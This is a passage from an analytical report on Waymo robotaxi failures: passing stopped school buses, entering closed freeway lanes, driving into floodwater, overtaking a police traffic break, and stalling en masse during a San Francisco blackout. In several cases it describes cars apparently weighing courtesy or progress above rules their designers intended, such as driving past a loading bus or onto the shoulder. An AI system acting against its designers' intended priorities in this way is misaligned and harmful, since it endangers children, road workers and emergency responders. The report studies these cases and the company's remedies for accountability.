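That goal was to stop being an obstacle. Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". Comparing two numbers would be enough to produce the behaviour, without the deliberation that the phrase suggests.

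It is hard to imagine that any engineer wanted a car to drive past a bus that was unloading children, and the timing of Waymo's response also suggests that the behaviour was unintended. The company's engineers found the cause in October 2025 while investigating a rise in the number of stopped buses its cars were passing, and on October 30 a committee decided to fix it outside the normal release schedule. NHTSA had opened its investigation about two weeks earlier, so the decision wasn't entirely spontaneous, but it came almost five weeks before Waymo decided to file a recall.

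### Could Waymo have foreseen it?

The conflict between the two goals was foreseeable. Waymo's cars should keep out of a school bus's way except when it is loading or unloading, when they must stop for it. Anyone listing the situations in which a car might use a courtesy feature around a school bus would have thought of loading and unloading almost immediately.

It would have been harder to foresee that a new predictor would trigger the conflict. A predictor can become more accurate on average but less accurate in an unusual situation, and engineers who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

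Ordinary test driving might not have revealed the problem either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all from the seven weeks between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate must have been higher, because many buses have no camera to record a violation, but a test fleet could still have driven for a long time without encountering the problem. Testing each new release on a few hundred recorded encounters with stopped school buses would have cost far less and would probably have exposed the problem. Waymo hasn't said whether it ran such a test before August.

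Perhaps nobody at Waymo had thought of the interaction that caused the behaviour, but the behaviour was not strictly unforeseeable. Waymo could also control it, at least at the level of the fleet, by changing every car's software or keeping the cars off the road at certain hours.

### The hotfix and the recall

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the release with the new predictor |
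| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first event Waymo later links to the behaviour |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive the 12 citations it links to the behaviour |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
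| November 20 | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The first event in Waymo's chronology happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the two may be separate events. Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring and reports that the car slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped. Neither document connects the two events.

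Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but NHTSA had been pressing the company. In November, Tanya Topka, the director of the agency's defects office, emailed to ask whether Waymo had a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it had stopped driving at school hours. Waymo had not stopped, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools.

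Between late October and mid-November, the company knew why its cars were passing stopped school buses, but people at Waymo decided to keep the cars running at school hours while they tested and installed the hotfix. That decision is the easiest part of the case to attribute. Temporarily excluding a few hours each weekday from the operational design domain would have prevented most of the risk. It would also have left passengers without the service at busy times and sent some of them back to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

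### Austin's violations

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) was well placed to notice what the cars were doing because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter of November 20, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

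Five of these came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to assure it that software updates were in place. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and a junction where every other vehicle had stopped. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

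Waymo only began installing the hotfix on November 5 and didn't finish until November 17, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software when they committed the violations. The violations therefore don't prove that the hotfix failed, but if any of the cars did have the old software, the reassurance was premature.

Waymo refused the demand but did work with the district. Ekbatani reports that in early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, quoted in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the work as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and claimed a "material improvement" in its cars' performance. It didn't say whether it would use the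 data to train its networks or only to test them.

Waymo's study of light patterns suggests that it had some doubt about how well its software recognised the signals, and did not see the problem as only one of courtesy. Four hours in a parking lot could help with recognition, because makes of bus differ in their lights and stop arms. It would help less in situations that depend on traffic, such as when a row of other cars is driving past the bus.

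Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that there were "another two or three violations" after the test. By mid-January the total had reached 24, an increase of five in about eight weeks. That is roughly 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. Holidays account for part of the drop, and the numbers are small, but they are consistent with a fix that removed some of the causes and left others.

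### Violations that courtesy doesn't explain

Waymo's cars seem to have passed stopped buses before the August release. Waymo reported that its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the earlier rate wasn't zero. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, so at least one probably happened months before the new predictor existed.

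The accounts of what the cars did also vary. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports that in videos from Austin, only some of the cars slowed or stopped before driving on. Hafezizadeh said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. The courtesy mechanism could explain the cars that stopped and then went, but probably not those that never slowed down, because Waymo describes the software as first yielding and then changing course.

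Waymo connected only 12 citations to the behaviour, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. The gap may be partly because a violation on video doesn't always lead to a citation that reaches the company. Waymo may also have examined some of the incidents and found another cause.

Human drivers pass Austin's stopped school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. Hafezizadeh put the total at a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras. If about half of those fell between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 were roughly 0.7 percent of them. That share doesn't show whether the cars did better or worse than people, because a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered. A robotaxi that drives all day presumably meets more of them than a commuter does. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA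 asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had encountered.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The comparison helps in judging how much danger the cars add to a city, but it has no bearing on whether the cars did what their designers wanted. Most of the human drivers presumably didn't notice the bus or were in a hurry, and neither would be true of a better-designed car.

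### East Oltorf Street, January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The day was clear and dry. An empty Waymo was coming the other way in the left of two through-lanes, and the road had no central divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

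The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another passenger vehicle went by on its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The five besides the Waymo were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people.

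By this time the car should have had the hotfix for almost two months. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that courtesy was involved. The software stopped the car and requested help determining whether the bus's signals were active, and the answer was wrong. If the signals had been inactive, Waymo's designers would have wanted the car to go. So this was a failure of representation, like the Cruise car's wrong estimate of the point of impact, except that the false information came from a person.

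The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake, so the possible reasons given here are guesses. A left-turn lane and the lane in which three vehicles had just passed lay between the Waymo and the bus, so traffic may have blocked the camera's view at times. Strobing lights are dark for part of every cycle and could look inactive in a still image or a choppy video. Seeing several drivers go past may also have persuaded the assistant that the bus wasn't loading.

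The assistant made the immediate error, but Waymo had designed the system so that one person's answer could release the car. Waymo's prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant either that it wasn't a school bus or that its lights were off. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait while its own cameras detected anything like a flashing red light or an extended arm. Waiting too long for a bus usually delays other drivers by a minute or two. But a car could get stuck facing a bus that had broken down with its lights on, and a person would then have to release it anyway.

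The East Oltorf Street incident shows that making a car wait for a human's confirmation before moving, which seemed a good idea after the Cruise crash, protects people only if the human can see well and has time to look. Extra confirmations would also add to assistants' workload, which becomes a problem when many cars request help at once.

NHTSA had already identified this weak point. In an information request on December 3, almost six weeks before the incident, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant used to decide whether a car could proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the assistants' interface.

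On January 14, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus that was serving a special-needs route. The NTSB opened an investigation on January 23 that covers both incidents and similar ones in the city. When it released its preliminary account in March, it had not determined a probable cause for any of them.

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the hotfix was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, nearly three quarters of the cars the company owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix on November 17, 2025, the agency said in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims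 Journal, 2026). NHTSA will also try to determine what caused these later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply and reports that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing.

Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The new predictor was in general use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and the query opened just over 50 weeks later. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, about 85 percent of them would have come after the hotfix. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly number fell by about four-fifths. School holidays would make the real improvement smaller, and growth in Waymo's driving would make it larger. NHTSA's statement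 therefore shows that incidents continued after the hotfix, but the hotfix may still have made them less frequent.

Waymo's reply has similar limits. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and the authorities follow up. Still, all of Austin's school buses have cameras, and the district had strong reason to keep counting violations. If Waymo's cars got no citations there in the spring and the start of the autumn term, that would be a real improvement over 1.5 violations a week.

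For the question of agency, the causes of the later incidents matter more than their number. If the courtesy feature still overrode the duty to stop in circumstances the hotfix hadn't covered, the cars were still pursuing a goal in a way Waymo had by then explicitly rejected. If the software misread lights or stop arms, the incidents were ordinary perception failures. If assistants gave wrong answers, as one did on East Oltorf Street, the incidents came from human errors that Waymo's procedures allowed to affect the cars' driving. The later incidents may well have had more than one of these causes among them.

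In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for records that could distinguish these causes, which video from outside the car would rarely do. For each incident, it requested recordings of any remote assistance, a reconstruction showing the paths the software had planned and predicted, and Waymo's explanation of the decision.

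## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes and on flooded roads

In spring 2026, a Waymo car slowed down for floodwater and then drove into it, and others passed between traffic cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo filed a recall for each problem. It responded to the flooding by keeping cars away from roads that might flood. For the closed lanes, it changed how the software ranks hazards, but by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

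### Slowing down for a flood

On April 20, 2026, during extreme weather, an empty Waymo reached a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, Quartz (2026) reported. The speed limit was 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and kept going, and the water was in fact impassable. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo described the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways".

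Waymo didn't explain why the car slowed instead of stopping, but a developer could have had reasons for this. Most water on roads is shallow, its depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would risk rear-end collisions. Slowing down is a compromise that works well if the water is shallow, but if it is deep, the car still has to stop to avoid driving into the flood.

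The software had registered the danger, so a failure of perception doesn't fully explain what happened. If the planner gave more weight to making progress or avoiding a rear-end collision than to the water, the car was pursuing a goal in a way its designers rejected. But Waymo may have specified that on fast roads the car should slow down but not stop for water it was unsure about, in which case the car did what Waymo intended. The behavior was limited to faster roads, which suggests that the car's response depended on the type of road, though that could come from a written threshold or from training.

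On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but didn't change how they made decisions. A car was less likely to reach the same water the next day, but if it had, it would presumably still have driven in.

With a limit like this, the car doesn't need to judge the water correctly, but somebody has to predict the flood, and passengers lose the service in some storms that turn out to be harmless. NHTSA treated the limit as an interim measure, marking the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and requiring an amended report describing the remedy. That makes sense if Waymo intends to drive in those conditions again, but a permanent limit could be an adequate remedy if Waymo were content to stay off such roads in heavy rain.

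### Two ways into a closed lane

The second recall, in June, covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for the cars entering construction zones at speed. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding another freeway hazard.

Waymo's cars failed to recognise construction zones six times in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. They drove past ramp-closure signs, which Waymo reported they did not recognise, and entered zones that road authorities had planned in advance. The designers would have wanted the cars to take the ramps if they had been open, so these were ordinary perception failures. They were also foreseeable, since a company can look up planned closures before its cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving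 until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into an active construction area. Waymo listed both causes for these incidents, joined by "and/or", but didn't name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had been avoiding one.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge of several lanes, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a post reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), Slade described the car going through cones, swerving near huge trucks and speeding away from the police. Trucks at a merge could lead a car to steer towards the cones, so his account fits the ranking explanation but doesn't prove it.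 Software that gave too little weight to a police car behind it could make the car look as if it was fleeing, even without a goal of escaping.

A car that recognises a closure but enters anyway, because its planner scores another hazard as worse, is pursuing safety in a way its designers reject. The school bus behaviour was similar, except that the competing goal there was courtesy. On the freeway, staying out of the closed lane and avoiding the other hazard were both matters of safety, so a general instruction to put safety first would not have determined which took priority.

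An invented example shows how the two causes interact. A truck is merging towards a Waymo and, for simplicity, the car can't avoid it by braking. The car can either stay in its lane, which the planner gives a penalty of 20, or move into the lane beyond the cones. To score the second option, the planner multiplies the penalty for entering a closed lane by the probability that the lane is closed. It then picks the option with the lower score.

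| Probability the software gives to a closure | Penalty for a closed lane: 15 | Penalty for a closed lane: 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Score 15, so the car enters | Score 200, so the car stays out |
| 5% | Score 0.75, so the car enters | Score 10, so the car enters |

With the low penalty, the car enters the lane even when the software's estimated probability of a closure is 100 percent. Raising the penalty to 200 corrects the ranking, but the car still enters whenever that estimate is below 10 percent. A roadside observer would see the same manoeuvre before and after the change.

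The developer can't keep raising the penalty either. If one stray cone makes the software assign a 20 percent probability to a closure, an open lane scores 40 and the car needlessly stays in the truck's way. Waymo's planner may work differently, but any planner that acts on uncertain information has some version of this problem.

### The June repair

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area incidents. Its Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. The company began installing new software on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

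The update made the software better at recognizing construction zones and changed how it ranked hazards, to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". It also made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

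Unlike the remedy for flooding, this one changed how the car weighs one danger against another. But the new ranking, the lower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles all depend on the software detecting at least a possible construction zone, so they don't help when it classifies a closed lane as open. Information about planned closures provides some backup if the crew puts out its cones where and when the schedule says.

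Passengers waited longer for freeway trips than the filing might suggest. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on July 29 that these trips were only then restarting, and a day later Barmann expected them in the Bay Area within days. Waymo may have restarted freeway driving in June with empty cars or in other cities.

### Closed lanes again

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase from the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo counted three more incidents on November 9, when three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of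 San Francisco (Rivers, 2026).

In the spring, Waymo had listed 13 incidents over 38 days. The 11 in the autumn occurred within 40 days. This suggests almost no improvement, but the comparison is rough because the cars' freeway mileage may have changed a lot and Waymo's spring list was incomplete.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Eleven incidents are too few to be very reassuring, because even if one in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9 percent chance of seeing none in 11 (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09).

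It is unclear whether the June repair fixed the original fault. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests poor recognition at least as much as poor ranking. The new recall also includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover. Waymo may therefore have corrected the ranking, with cars still entering closed lanes because they failed to recognise the closures. Only a ranking fault would mean that the cars were still pursuing a goal in a way Waymo had rejected in June.

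A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to overtake a California Highway Patrol car during a traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan found this confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

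This looks more like a ranking problem than the Burlingame incident does. Cars don't normally drive on the shoulder, so the software seems to have ranked something above that rule, perhaps making progress or keeping away from a swerving vehicle. If the software had recognised a police car controlling traffic and still chosen to pass, this would be unintended goal-directed conduct. If it had registered only a slow, erratic driver, the main error was in how it represented the police car, although passing on the shoulder would still be questionable. The June update may not have helped, because Waymo said the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen on a freeway where there is no construction.

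### California's restriction and the national pause

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless permits, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. He also mentioned the traffic break and pointed out that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

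Waymo then stopped its freeway service in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported the decision on November 17. The company had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said it would continue testing with trained specialists on board, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026).

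On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. As with the flooded roads, the company limited where its cars drive, this time after a software change had failed to solve the problem.

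### An officer out of sight

The other recall filed that day concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A car might stop for an officer's signal but then enter the junction without permission. Waymo filed the recall after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, Claims Journal reported. The recall applies to software older than an update of September 17, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, before it filed the recall.

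The software most likely treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. A person who sees a bus pass in front of a police officer assumes the officer is still there and still wants them to wait. Developers have to specify or train this kind of memory. Autoware's two-second limit for objects that drop out of the data would be far too short for an order to stop.

On this explanation, the car went because it had lost the information that the officer's order was in force, and its designers would have wanted it to go if there had been no order. The collision was therefore a failure of representation rather than a case of the car ranking its own progress above the officer's authority, though a witness might well have thought it was disobeying the police.

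It is still hard to decide how long the car should remember an order. If it waits until somebody releases it, it may sit at the junction long after the officer has left. Hogan raises other difficult cases, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light, or a diversion onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive. In the second case, an operating limit that protects road workers could leave the car unable to obey an officer.

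### Whether Waymo should have restricted the cars sooner

Waymo has corrected its software one situation at a time. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that, before the school bus and flood recalls, Waymo had recalled cars for misjudging how a towed vehicle would move and for how they responded to poles. Hogan expects this to continue "recall by recall" until the cars can handle the social side of driving. That may work, but the autumn incidents show that a repair can fail in the specific situation it was meant to fix.

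When Waymo changes its software to give construction zones more weight, it can't be sure what a car will do the next time cones appear beside a merging truck. So it would be wrong to assume that an engineer chose every manoeuvre, or could easily have prevented it by changing a number.

But Waymo could always keep its cars off freeways. It restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, and it changed the fleet's operating limits within hours of the San Antonio flood. The owner of Nyholm's randomising machine can likewise leave it switched off, and has more reason to do so after trying and failing to fix it. The recurring fault therefore makes Waymo less responsible for choosing each entry into a closed lane, but more responsible for letting its cars drive where they could enter one.

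There is a reasonable case for Waymo's decision to keep driving in October. The incidents were spread over five weeks, nobody was hurt, and taking its cars off freeways sends them, or the human drivers who replace them, through city junctions used by cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo also needs experience of unusual closures to improve its software.

These arguments were stronger before the first repair than after it. By October, Waymo knew that its cars had entered closed lanes in two regions, and it had already changed the software to prevent this. It could have gathered experience with specialists on board, as it is doing now. Road workers were most at risk, and they gained nothing from a passenger's faster trip. Waymo should probably have suspended driverless freeway trips after the first few autumn incidents, or at least kept its cars off stretches with scheduled roadworks while it found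 the cause.

Waymo's conduct in the days after November 11 is harder to defend. California had just called the cars an imminent hazard, but Waymo apparently continued to offer freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin until about November 17, even though road crews in Arizona were no better protected from the software than those in California.

Installing another update on every car won't be enough to show that the problem is solved, since Waymo had already done that by June 29. Supervised testing could provide better evidence, but Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes it meets. The tests would also have to include closures that no schedule lists, because a car's own recognition matters most there.

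## When a whole fleet acts alike: the San Francisco blackout and the honking car park

A Waymo could have driven past a school bus or into a closed freeway lane even if it had been the only one in the city. Other problems appear only when many cars run the same software in the same place. Waymo made choices that were sensible for one car but led to two such problems in San Francisco. In 2024, its cars in a car park kept the neighbours awake by honking at each other. In December 2025, a power cut led so many of its cars to request human help that the staff couldn't keep up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

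### The honking car park

Waymo's driverless cars began honking on July 28, 2024, in a car park at Second and Harrison Streets where they recharged and waited between trips, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The honking was worst around 4 a.m. Randol White, a neighbour, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that there was nobody he could go down and talk to.

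Waymo had recently added a feature that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it. According to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, the company said it "didn't quite anticipate" how often this would happen in its own car parks. Cars have to reverse much more often in a crowded car park than on a street. The feature makes sense on a street because a person backing out of a parking space may not have looked. In the car park, the reversing vehicle was usually another Waymo, whose sensors covered every direction, so the horn gave it no useful warning.

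Waymo needed several attempts to stop the noise. Its first update silenced the horns in the car park, but that night, according to The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, several cars missed the entrance, drove into a cul-de-sac next door, got stuck behind one another and honked there. Waymo then barred its cars from the cul-de-sac. A few days later, so many cars returned at once that a queue formed in the street. One car reversed towards the car behind it, which honked and backed up too, and so on down the line.

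The first update seems to have applied only inside the car park, which would explain why the honking moved just outside it. On August 19, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, apologised on a livestream that a neighbour, Sophia Tung, had set up to film the cars. He said Waymo had meant the cars to honk on public roads and never at each other in the car park, and that a further update, now on all the cars, had solved the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. Waymo also said it would love a feature that identified other Waymo cars, ABC7 News reported. Such a feature would deal with the cause wherever the cars met.

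The queue of reversing cars was a small cascade. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which analyses fleets of AI agents in finance, proves that such cascades have a sharp threshold. A cascade stays small if each event sets off fewer than one further event on average, but can spread through a large part of the fleet if each sets off more than one. In a single-file queue, each reversing car could set off only the car directly behind it, but the reversing could still pass all the way down the line. A human driver in the queue would probably have stopped it by honking and staying put.

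### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they stop and then take their turn. In some cases, a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer.

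For a single car, this precaution usually causes only a short delay, and without it the car could mistake a working red light for a dark one and drive into cross traffic. A person can also get the answer wrong, as one did about the school bus on East Oltorf Street, but a second check should still catch some errors. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

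The trouble came from many cars asking at about the same time. Waymo's filing gives this timeline:

| Time on December 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signal outages; Waymo's cars have no notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
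| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its passenger service and speeds up the recall |

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is about one for every 43 cars. If each operator could answer one request a minute and 80 requests came in every minute, the queue would grow by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last in line would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

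Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking others, which can cause further delays. To clear such a jam, staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspected that the industry has poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, though he was speculating about Waymo.

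Remote assistance is efficient because a few people can help many cars, provided that the cars need help at different times. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, found it substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows the weakness of staffing for average demand. It assumes that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours and estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could then cover the United States. If 147,000 cars needed help at once, there would be almost eight cars for each operator.

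### How many cars got stuck

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops there, an average of almost two per car. The Commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops.

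Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, which ended in manual retrieval, must therefore have been fewer than 4 percent:

1,593 × 0.04 = 63.72

So at most 63 stops can have required retrieval. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent if both figures cover the same events. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. If these were 64 separate stops, the share that ended with the car driving on would be 95.98 percent, so one retrieval may have fallen outside the period or been counted in both the 62 and the two.

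The 96 percent figure would count a car that waited three minutes for an answer the same as one that waited forty, as long as both then drove on by themselves, so it doesn't show that the stops were brief. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. On the other hand, some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since the count also includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop had happened at one, the cars would have waited less than two minutes at more than three-quarters of the crossings.

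According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Supervisor Myrna Melgar thought Waymo's support was adequate for ordinary days but not for a disaster.

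Carroll also said the cars' problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, whereas Waymo puts the surge at about 5 p.m. They may be counting from different points, because the lights didn't all fail at once. But Waymo had lost power at its own facilities by about 3 p.m., so it had some warning well before it suspended the service.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. This fairly describes the staffing and the late suspension, but the cars' design also mattered because it allowed them to wait for an answer in a traffic lane. According to Smith, a system that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

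### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive this information, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert, which should let staff respond sooner. At the hearing, the company said it had improved training for its hotline staff and set up a way to prioritize problems. It would not say how many staff it had added for surges, or commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. Since July 1, 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

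Marking a region reduces the demand for help, which is probably better than hiring enough people to answer 800 cars at once. But it also creates another shared input, so if somebody marks the wrong area, every car there will get the same false information. The cars must also cross more junctions without a second check, so any mistake in how the software handles dark signals will matter more.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again, in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck. Many people nearby lost phone service, and Koopman explained in ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car without communications can't get help. He added that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Information about blackouts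 would not have solved the loss of communications or the shortage of assistants.

### Why tests of one car miss this

Suppose each of 800 cars needs help one percent of the time. If they need it independently, about eight will need it at any given moment, and there will almost never be more than 20. If a common cause makes them all need help at the same times, the average is still eight, but usually no car needs help and occasionally all 800 do. A developer who tested only one car couldn't tell these cases apart, because the car would need help one percent of the time in both.

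*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves a general version of this. As a fleet grows, the risks specific to each agent average out, but the risk from a model they all share does not. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains a related rule that safety engineers use for backups. Two identical systems in different buildings protect against a fire in one building, but protecting against a design fault requires systems with different designs.

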